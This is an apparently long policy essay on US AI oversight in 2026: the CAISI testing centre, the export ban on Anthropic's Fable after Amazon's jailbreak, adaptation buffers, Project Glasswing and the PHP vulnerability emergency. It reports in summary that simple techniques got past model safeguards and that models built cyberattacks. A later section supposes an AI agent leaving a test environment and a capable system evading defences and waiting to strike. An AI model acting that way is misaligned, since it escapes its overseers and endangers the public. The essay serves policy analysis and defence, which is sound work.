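The centre was in a weak position throughout these events. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His replacement, Fall, whom MeriTalk describes as an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier, took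 over as acting director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the resignation reported that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News found the post still vacant in November.

The centre's public output shrank over the same months. In May the Commerce Department took down a part of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports while they put that month's order into effect. The White House finalised the order's testing framework in August, but the centre still wasn't publishing three months later.

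Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help people who want to do the same. Other findings can still be published. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this case in a letter to the White House on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA had an important role and asked that CAISI be free to work alongside it and to publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He cited CAISI's published evaluations, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The publication halt therefore had a drawback even for people whose main concern is competition with China.

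In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Lutnick had apparently invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House was not simply taking another department's staff.

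Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. The June events lend some support to the second view. CAISI had skilled testers, but the people who made the decision worked elsewhere, and testers working near Kratsios or Cairncross are more likely to be present for the next one. That would not guarantee influence, since Bessent had more to do with the shutdown than either of them.

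The events of the whole year strengthen the critics' worry. An administration that only wanted better advice had little need to stop the centre from publishing it. Once assessments are private, an official can ignore an inconvenient one without anybody outside noticing, and Congress cannot compare a decision with the evidence for it. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but keeping assessments private makes this easier to do and harder to detect. A larger budget would not settle the matter, because the White House had asked Congress for more money for the centre before the October plan.

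AISI shows that a testing body can be close to power and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director it appointed in 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Transformer judged AISI more influential than CAISI. It noted that the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and credit none to CAISI.

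That count is a rough measure because developers choose what to put in those reports, and CAISI may have shared findings that were classified or that the companies kept private. AISI also has far more money and staff than CAISI, so its better record may not be due to its place in government. Its influence has not yet faced a test like CAISI's in June, since no British minister has had to decide in an afternoon whether to shut down a model.

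### Overreaction and helplessness

In July, two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, drew a general lesson from these events. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that a government without enough capacity is liable either to overreact to a frightening model, because a crackdown is the only response it has, or to have no useful response and have to accept the model's effects on society.

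Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect overreaction because security agencies will step in when civilian ones are weak. Security agencies favour secrecy and central control, and without established tests and standards they can easily persuade politicians that a ban is the only safe choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also fear "governance by streetlight", in which the government acts on whatever happens to come to its attention. A developer that finds a biological danger in its own model might then keep quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

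A government is more likely to be helpless when a decision can't be reversed, such as releasing an open-weight model or exporting advanced chips, or when a defence takes years to build. Mythos was an easier problem because the owners of important software could start repairing it within weeks. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer, so a government that waits for a model with dangerous biological capabilities to appear will probably start too late.

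The shutdown of Fable fits the argument about overreaction fairly well. The June order gave nobody the power to demand a repair, so once persuasion failed, officials used an export law. The restriction cut off American users as well as foreign ones, and it covered Mythos 5 even though Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards. The shutdown also showed the streetlight problem, because the government restricted only Anthropic's models although other companies' models could reproduce what Amazon had found.

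Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the ban. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first measure. With a shared scale, both sides might have discussed that result before the deadline instead of afterwards.

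The ban was defensible if it made attacks on banks or power grids less likely. On 12 June officials could not be certain that the jailbreak was narrow, and an interruption of less than three weeks does much less damage than a wave of such attacks. But the ban could have done little about the behaviour Amazon reported if attackers could get the same help from eight other models. It also took a useful tool away from defenders, who often ask a model the same questions as attackers do. Moussouris called the ban a regulatory overreaction of the kind that happens when too few experts advise on how closely defence resembles attack.

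Too few experts advised, but the government did employ some, and CAISI had the skill and access to test the model. The government lacked an established procedure for CAISI's testers to advise the people deciding, and a legal power milder than a worldwide ban. Twice as many engineers at the centre would probably have changed little on 12 June unless somebody had consulted them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins's explanation therefore works best if capacity includes procedure and authority as well as staff.

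Bad relations between Anthropic and the government also explain part of the outcome. Anthropic had already fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the dispute about the Korean firm had made the NSA suspicious before Fable appeared. People on both sides told Axios that communication was poor. An equally weak government on better terms with the company might have called, waited a week and received a fix.

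The GPT-5.6 case suggests that weak capacity doesn't always lead to a crackdown. It was quite different from the Anthropic ban, although Leicht and Phillips-Robins group the two as a single change of course. The same agencies, with no more capacity than two weeks earlier, dealt with a similar model through a request and a limited release that lasted 13 days. OpenAI had involved the government early, and its model was not yet on sale, so holding it back disrupted far fewer people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI was negotiating with the Anthropic ban in mind.

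These events offer less evidence about whether the government was helpless. The closest example is Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws as Fable and came from a Chinese company that Lutnick could not shut down with a letter. If those abilities were as routine as Anthropic believed, accepting them was sensible. A foreign model with a rare and dangerous ability would have been a harder test of the argument, but no foreign developer published one.

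One case also cannot show how often weak capacity leads to bad decisions. This one attracted attention because it went badly, and no one knows what a better-prepared government would have done after the same phone call. It does not show how CAISI usually performs, either. If CAISI's testers privately warned a developer about a flaw and the developer fixed it before release, the public would probably never hear of it, especially while the centre is not publishing its work.

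## The argument that defences must grow with capability

A better-prepared government might have handled Fable more calmly in June 2026, but people could still have found the same software flaws with Kimi K2.7. Overseeing one developer does little about what other companies' models can do. Many AI policy researchers therefore want governments to strengthen society's defences as well. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

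1. Oversight leaves some residual risk, however well an agency does its work.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread beyond the developers that governments oversee.
3. Some people will therefore misuse these capabilities or cause accidents with them.
4. How much harm follows depends on society's defences as well as on the models.
5. To keep the harm from growing, society must therefore improve its defences as capability increases.

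OpenAI makes a brief version of this argument in its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026). It accepts that no evaluation process, assessment regime or single organisation "can eliminate every risk", and concludes that defences and public institutions have to improve alongside AI. Later in the blueprint, it goes further and says that defences should grow faster than the means of attack. Defences that only kept pace would leave harm at the level it had already reached.

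OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells frontier models and others would pay for much of the defence. A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) had also recommended resilience, but warned that it should not excuse risks preventable at the source. But the argument is older than the blueprint, and most of the people who developed it did not sell AI models.

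### Where the argument came from

*Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (September 2023), by Christopher Mouton and Caleb Lucas of the RAND Corporation, applies to AI the idea of measure and countermeasure, in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, so neither side's advantage lasts. It concludes that policy will almost always lag behind the technology. It recommends "sequential robustness", which means using the solutions that already exist, working on the problems that have none, and continuing to study new threats instead of waiting for an ideal plan.

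In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that governments couldn't simply control the models instead of constantly adjusting, because models of a given ability become cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individual citizens.

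Bernardi and colleagues compare the alternative with climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation received about 27% of the world's climate finance. They thought work on advanced AI was much more lopsided, with most of it aimed at changing the models or restricting who could use them.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, wanted governments to look beyond the safety of commercial products to what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. They proposed that the United States and its allies assess such threats together, develop countermeasures and prepare for attacks. The countermeasures would probably need advanced AI, just as vaccine research needs dangerous pathogens. This would put the state in an awkward position,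 because it would depend on the companies it oversees for its defence.

In 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Policy can target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the skill to help a beginner attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier stays expensive, so a government can watch the few companies that do, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone who owned a large field.

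Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Later writers have mostly repeated the case for defence but paid less attention to this time limit. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), for example, proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn how a network normally behaves and react to anything unusual.

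### The arithmetic of harm

A formula shows what the conclusion requires:

expected harm = capable actors × attempts per actor × share that succeed × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups can attack hospitals' computers. Each makes ten attempts a year, 20% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. If a cheaper AI model raises the number of capable groups to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the harm rises to $2 billion. Hospitals would have to cut the success rate from 20% to 2% to bring the harm back to $200 million by stopping attacks alone. They could also halve the success rate to 10% and reduce the damage from each success to $200,000, perhaps with better backups and regular practice at restoring their systems.

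Because the terms multiply, a small change in one can undo hard work on another. If each group also doubled its attempts, the success share would have to fall to 1%. Attempts are getting much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two models' costs on cyber tasks that both could complete every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many attempts. Attackers also need staff, targets and a way to collect their money, so the number of real attacks would not rise 45-fold.

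Different policies act on different terms of the formula. Export controls, safeguards and limits on release reduce the number of capable actors. Bernardi and colleagues sort the remaining measures into avoidance (making people less likely to try), defence (making attempts fail) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards). For example, a company that gives few employees access to its secrets is using defence, and if it also plants false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which to trust, it is using remedy. The formula is a more detailed version of one that the Federation of American Scientists takes from national security planning, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence.

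Halving any term halves the harm, so oversight that keeps a capability from half of the people who would misuse it reduces harm as much as a defence that stops half of their attacks. The need for defence is not a reason to abandon oversight, and a society with weak oversight will need stronger defences.

The formula has weaknesses. Its terms affect one another, since criminals who keep failing may give up and a few well-publicised successes may attract imitators. An average also counts a thousand small thefts the same as one catastrophe if the total losses match. Nobody knows the real numbers, particularly how many people would attack if they could. The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting losses.

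### How long the buffer lasts

If work on a defence starts when a dangerous capability first appears, the public will be exposed for

time to build the defence − adaptation buffer

If a defence takes 24 months to build and the buffer is 6 months, the exposure lasts 18 months. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles at least every eight months. If open-weight models kept up that pace throughout the exposure, attackers' models could complete tasks nearly five times as long at the end as at the start, and the defence would have been built for weaker models than attackers were by then using.

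However, most defences give some protection before they are finished. Suppose a government secures its hospitals at a steady rate over the 24 months. A quarter of them are safe when the buffer ends, and the rest follow over the next 18 months. The total exposure is equivalent to leaving every hospital unprotected for a little under seven months. It is lower still if the government starts with the hospitals that would suffer most.

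The best available measure of the buffer is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

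For defenders, the lag on the day of release matters more than the current lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, so defenders had about two months to prepare after that level of general ability first appeared publicly. The lag has grown since then only because no better open-weight model has come out. The lag of American open-weight models matters less, because attackers can download the Chinese model. For the same reason, the United States could do little to give defenders more time by restricting only American open-weight models.

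The estimated lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's October 2026 comparison, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's lower figure comes from short tasks that test particular skills, and its higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks.

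| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months (Chinese); about 6 months (American) |

Benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. But AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also cautions against using results on hacking to draw conclusions about other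 fields, so none of these figures measures the buffer for biology.

Governments can lengthen the buffer. Toner supports limited efforts to delay a capability's spread, and better forecasting so that work on defences can begin sooner. In the example above, delaying the spread by six months would cut the exposure from 18 months to 12, and a forecast that let work begin twelve months sooner would remove the rest. Developers also know what a model can do before they release it, so they can give defenders extra time by telling them early. This is a good reason for governments to invest in testing, even though testing cannot prove a model safe.

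Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest example of a company using the buffer deliberately. The trusted organisations that received the model early found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Five months after Mythos was announced, they reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but AISI similarly found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. Five months was enough to find thousands of flaws, though getting every user to install a repair takes longer than finding the flaw.

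### Are the premises true?

Few people dispute that testing leaves some risk, and the measurements of the lag are strong evidence that capabilities spread, at least in hacking. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, appear to agree. In June 2026 they called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users.

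The third premise, that some people will misuse what they can get, is almost certainly true of hacking, which already supports a criminal industry. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that AI's cyber risks started to materialise in October 2026, when a series of critical software flaws became public. The premise is less certain in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that a biological attacker needs much more than information. If a model gives ten times as many people the necessary knowledge, the number of capable actors may rise by much less than tenfold.

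The fourth premise holds where defences exist. A hospital with good backups loses days of work to an attack that might close a hospital without them for a month. But the premise is of little help with threats that nobody yet knows how to defend against.

The argument needs another premise, that controlling the spread of a capability for long is impossible or too burdensome. A government that could keep the number of capable actors from rising would not need better defences to hold the harm steady. Toner's point about falling prices supports this premise well for software that anyone can copy, but less well where an attacker needs something physical that governments can track, such as made-to-order DNA.

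The phrase "as capability increases" is also too broad, because some capabilities, such as translating poetry, require no public defence. A dangerous skill that exists only in a closely guarded model threatens the public less than the same skill in a model that anyone can download, although theft, accidents and jailbreaks can make the guarded skill available sooner. Society needs a defence against each dangerous capability by the time attackers are likely to have that capability. This standard is easier to meet than matching the best model on every measure, and it gives officials a list of deadlines. But the list will keep growing as models improve, and some deadlines may be only two months away.

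### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

If attackers and defenders gained equally from every new model, defences would improve without much planning. Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of software gives some grounds for optimism. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download them, including criminals, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

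Defenders have another advantage, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and a repair works against every attacker. If a program has 1,000 serious flaws and its owner repairs 95% of them, 50 remain. An attacker with a 2% chance of finding any particular flaw then has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Repairing 99% leaves ten flaws and reduces that chance to 18%. If AI lets the owner repair 99.9%, the chance falls to 2%. Most of the reduction comes from the last few repairs, so a strong AI model could help a careful owner more than it helps the attacker.

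Many owners aren't that careful, and new versions of a program bring new flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are badly defended. A repair can also help an attacker by revealing the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

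Some people argue that defenders with the latest model can always beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. A newer model may help design a vaccine against a virus that an older one helped create, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. That work can take longer than the defender's lead in AI, which lasts months. AI seems likely to favour defenders where they can repair a system quickly and centrally, and attackers where protection depends on many slow organisations or on physical production.

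### Resilience and loss of control

Most of this argument concerns people who misuse AI, and it is less clear whether it also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Zelikow and colleagues include loss of control among the threats governments should assess, and Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. Toner explicitly leaves AI takeover out of the argument about buffers. Societies have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, though they have long experience with technologies that give dangerous people better tools.

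Ordinary defences probably help against a model of limited ability. A company that repairs its software, restricts its passwords and monitors its network is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has left a test environment. The attack by a model on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the incidents at Anthropic and AISI were problems of this kind.

The formula is much less useful for a very capable system with harmful aims, which might be the only actor. That system could avoid strong defences, wait for a better moment and attempt only what was likely to succeed, so defenders could learn little from past failure rates. If defenders relied on the same model, or one with similar training, their protection could fail when they needed it. Recovery might also be impossible, because it requires people who still control the institutions that carry it out. Resilience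 may give defenders more time in the early stages of such an event, but it is a poor substitute for prevention.

### Who should supply the defence?

Companies already provide a large share of society's defences. Software makers fix their products, banks look for fraud, and security firms sell protection to both. They have good commercial reasons to prevent losses to their own customers, but much less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. A laboratory that detects a new disease early helps the whole country, including people who never paid for it, and a clinic with weak security can give attackers a route into its partners' systems. Governments usually have to fund, require or organise such defences.

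In the default scenario of Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), governments adapt too slowly and security against AI misuse passes into private hands. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras, private cities check vehicles and test waste water for engineered pathogens, and people who stay in the countryside risk raids by roving militias. Parts of the forecast now look doubtful. Hammond expected the gap between open and proprietary models to be wider by about 2030, but AISI has since found it narrowing in hacking ability. The economic point is still sound, though: private protection can be excellent for its customers and leave everyone else exposed.

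A state that is too slow to oversee a few AI companies may also be too slow to protect thousands of hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit is a serious difficulty. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not known for doing well. Restricting one company takes only a decision by the executive branch, and it puts the cost on the business that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan consider resilience the better policy, but they suspect that this difference is why governments have invested so little in it.

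Supporters of this argument reply that defence is spread across many organisations. A hospital that neglects its backups doesn't stop others from restoring theirs, whereas an agency's misjudgement of a model may affect everyone who uses it. Partial success is therefore worth more in defence than in a system that has to stop every dangerous release. This makes a weak government less of an obstacle, but it doesn't help hospitals that can't afford to protect themselves.

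### How much protection is too much?

The need for protection has no obvious limit. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people, and cities could not survive for long.

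Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes in advance, no effective global authority exists, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom considers possible ways of leaving it, including a compulsory "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that would let the authorities watch everyone continuously. He does not recommend the tag, and he says the hypothesis may or may not be true.

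In Bostrom's example, one success does so much damage that no realistic defence could make the share of attempts that succeed low enough. The only remaining way to limit the harm is to reduce the number of attempts, and a government would have to watch people to bring that number close to zero.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways advanced AI could endanger liberty. It uses the "narrow corridor" idea of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only while the state and society keep each other's power in balance. Cheap surveillance and automated officials could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain. If private groups gain powerful AI faster than the state does, they could leave an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern or to keep its citizens' loyalty. Bostrom's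 tag is an example of the first danger, and Hammond's private cities are an example of the second.

Both dangers affect the case for stronger defences. If a government does nothing while AI-assisted criminals shut down hospitals, people may turn to private protectors or to a politician who promises order by any means. Monitoring everyone in response would itself damage liberty. Bullock and colleagues want technology that protects privacy, and officials who keep meaningful control over automated decisions. These safeguards would make surveillance less dangerous, but citizens would still have to trust the people who run it.

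Supporters of resilience reply that most defences, such as software repairs, backups, vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, make targets stronger without requiring anyone to watch the public. Toner presents the adaptation buffer as the less authoritarian choice because indefinite control would need increasingly intrusive enforcement as dangerous models became cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions can weaken defence. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory access to private messages. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure banking and commerce online.

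This reply is only partly convincing, because some defensive measures do involve watching people, and calling them "resilience" does not settle whether they are acceptable. Bernardi and colleagues list checks that social media users are human as a possible protection for elections, and these could affect almost everyone who speaks online. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is much less intrusive, because it applies to a small number of customers buying something unusual.

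Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better test. They consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not cause it, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The export ban on Fable had all three to some degree. A stockpile of masks restricts nobody, and a legislature can approve it in an ordinary budget.

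Bostrom could answer that a true black ball would justify extraordinary measures, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution altogether, so they disagree partly about facts. Hacking does not look like a black ball, because owners can repair software and restore systems after most attacks. An engineered pandemic is a harder case, because it could spread before anyone identified it. Whether it would be a black ball depends on how quickly countries could detect it, protect their workers and produce a vaccine.

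## Cyber and biological defence in practice

Hacking and biological attack are the two dangers with the most evidence on how well defences work. In both fields, a warning protects people only after somebody has confirmed the danger, made a remedy, distributed it and put it to use. Different organisations are responsible for these steps, and most of them do not take orders from a government. Cyber defences faced several serious tests in 2026. Biological defences last faced a comparable test in 2020, so the evidence about them is older and comes partly from experiments.

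### What early access achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders early access to Mythos. Its partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. Finding flaws used to be the slow part of the work, but Anthropic now considers the slow part to be verifying, disclosing and repairing them.

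The repair figures support this. By the same date, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Only 97 of these flaws, about 6%, had confirmed repairs. The rate was higher for serious flaws. By Anthropic's estimate, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had disclosed, or 14%. The alliance's figure of under 1% for repairs of everything Glasswing found is misleading, because it divides the open-source repairs by a total that includes flaws in the partners' own products. The partners may have repaired many of those without announcing it.

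The 6% is an early count, taken when Glasswing was less than two months old. By convention, maintainers often get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Later figures would be a fairer test, but they are hard to use. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and its dates did not show when a finding had become public, so outsiders can't use them to work out how long a typical repair took. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to hide the details of an unrepaired flaw, but publishing a monthly count of repairs would help attackers very little.

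Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. They were also sorting through a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people. If a project receives 30 valid reports a month and can repair 10 flaws, it has a backlog of 120 after six months. If a better model doubled the reports to 60 a month, the backlog would be 300. If reports stayed at 30 and more staff doubled the repairs to 20, it would be 60. A longer backlog does not by itself make the software more dangerous, because the flaws were there before anybody reported them. The danger comes when attackers get a model that can build attacks itself, as they did with GLM-5.3.

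AI companies have started to put more effort into fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual move from finding flaws to helping people disclose them, fix them and install the repaired software. OpenAI wrote that vulnerability reports alone "do not protect anyone". OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company's own programme, in which security engineers check each finding before it reaches a maintainer and then help to write and test the repair. Such help adds labour that small projects lack, for as long as the companies choose to pay for it.

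### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers had to repair two flaws that could let an attacker without a password run code on a server. *PHP2Shell*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), and Constantin's reports for The Next Web give most of the dates.

| Date | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer notices one of the flaws, but the team cannot agree on a repair | PHP's core developers |
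| 30 July 2026 | A researcher starts looking for a way to attack PHP | Calif, a security firm, in an audit that OpenAI funded |
| 11 August | Researchers report a working attack | Calif, and OpenAI separately |
| 17 October | Decoy servers record an apparent attack | Unknown attacker |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks, and a video of the attack appears by mistake | Unknown source, then Calif |
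| 21 October | The repair comes out a day early | PHP's maintainers |
| 30 October | Many servers still lack the repair | Hosting companies and website owners |

Calif took 12 days from starting its search to reporting an attack, and the public waited another 71 days for the fix. The comparison slightly overstates AI's contribution, because the researcher already knew PHP's history of flaws and considered that knowledge more important than the choice of model. The 71 days included private work with the largest hosting companies so they could protect their customers before attackers learned the details.

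A faster search could not have removed the obstacles to the repair. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that the developers considered several repairs in 2024. One would have stopped older programs from working, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The small team worked by consensus and kept postponing the choice. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language, blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

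Money for security had begun to arrive shortly before the emergency. PHP runs on most of the world's websites, and in May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund. The team leader's post was full-time but lasted only six months, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that once the news leaked, the European Union's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. This was a crude form of resilience, since taking a website offline keeps out its readers as well as intruders. Many operators were also unprepared to install the patch. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were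 Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes them spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had worked.

Accounts of the attacks seem to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports "mass activity" soon after the release, while *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports no initial wave of mass hacks. Both can be right if attackers tried many servers and broke into few. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but it had no reports of mass exploitation.

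Whittaker credits the private distribution of the patch, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The case is good evidence that early warning works when a few large hosting companies can protect millions of customers at once. It is much weaker evidence for small, forgotten servers, which nobody can update centrally. An intruder on one of those servers might go unnoticed for months.

### What a government can order

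Governments gave advice during the PHP emergency but carried out none of the main steps. A private firm found the attack, a nonprofit's developers repaired the flaw, and hosting companies and website owners installed the repair. The main American civilian agency for this work, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has an annual budget of just under $3 billion. Its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, the year before Mythos appeared, though it is still far larger than the American AI testing centre. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by almost $500 million.

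CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Its 2021 directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix a recent flaw after it was added. CISA can shorten the deadline in an emergency. In September 2025, while hackers were breaking into Cisco firewalls, it gave agencies a little over a day to examine their devices and install updates.

These orders do not bind hospitals, power companies or city governments, for which the catalogue is only advice. The catalogue also lists a flaw only when there is evidence that somebody is already exploiting it. That was a sensible way to set priorities when most flaws never led to an attack, but it gives less protection when a cheap model can turn a published fix into an attack before users have installed the update, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

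### When a repair causes the failure

Faster repair has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, with no attacker involved.

A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 raised the same worry. They affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. That does not show that hurried repairs caused the other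 outages, and Microsoft denied that its own stemmed from AI.

An owner has to weigh the danger of a hurried repair against the danger of waiting. Suppose a hurried repair has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 outage, an expected cost of $500. A week of testing cuts that chance to 0.1% and the expected cost to $50, but it also leaves a 0.1% chance of a $1 million break-in during the week. The expected cost of waiting is then $1,050, so the owner should hurry. If the flaw is hard to exploit and the chance of a break-in is only 0.01%, the expected cost of waiting is $150, and waiting is the better choice. With thousands of new flaws, owners need good information about which ones attackers can use. A government could supply much of that information even where it cannot order a repair.

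### Weaknesses in encryption

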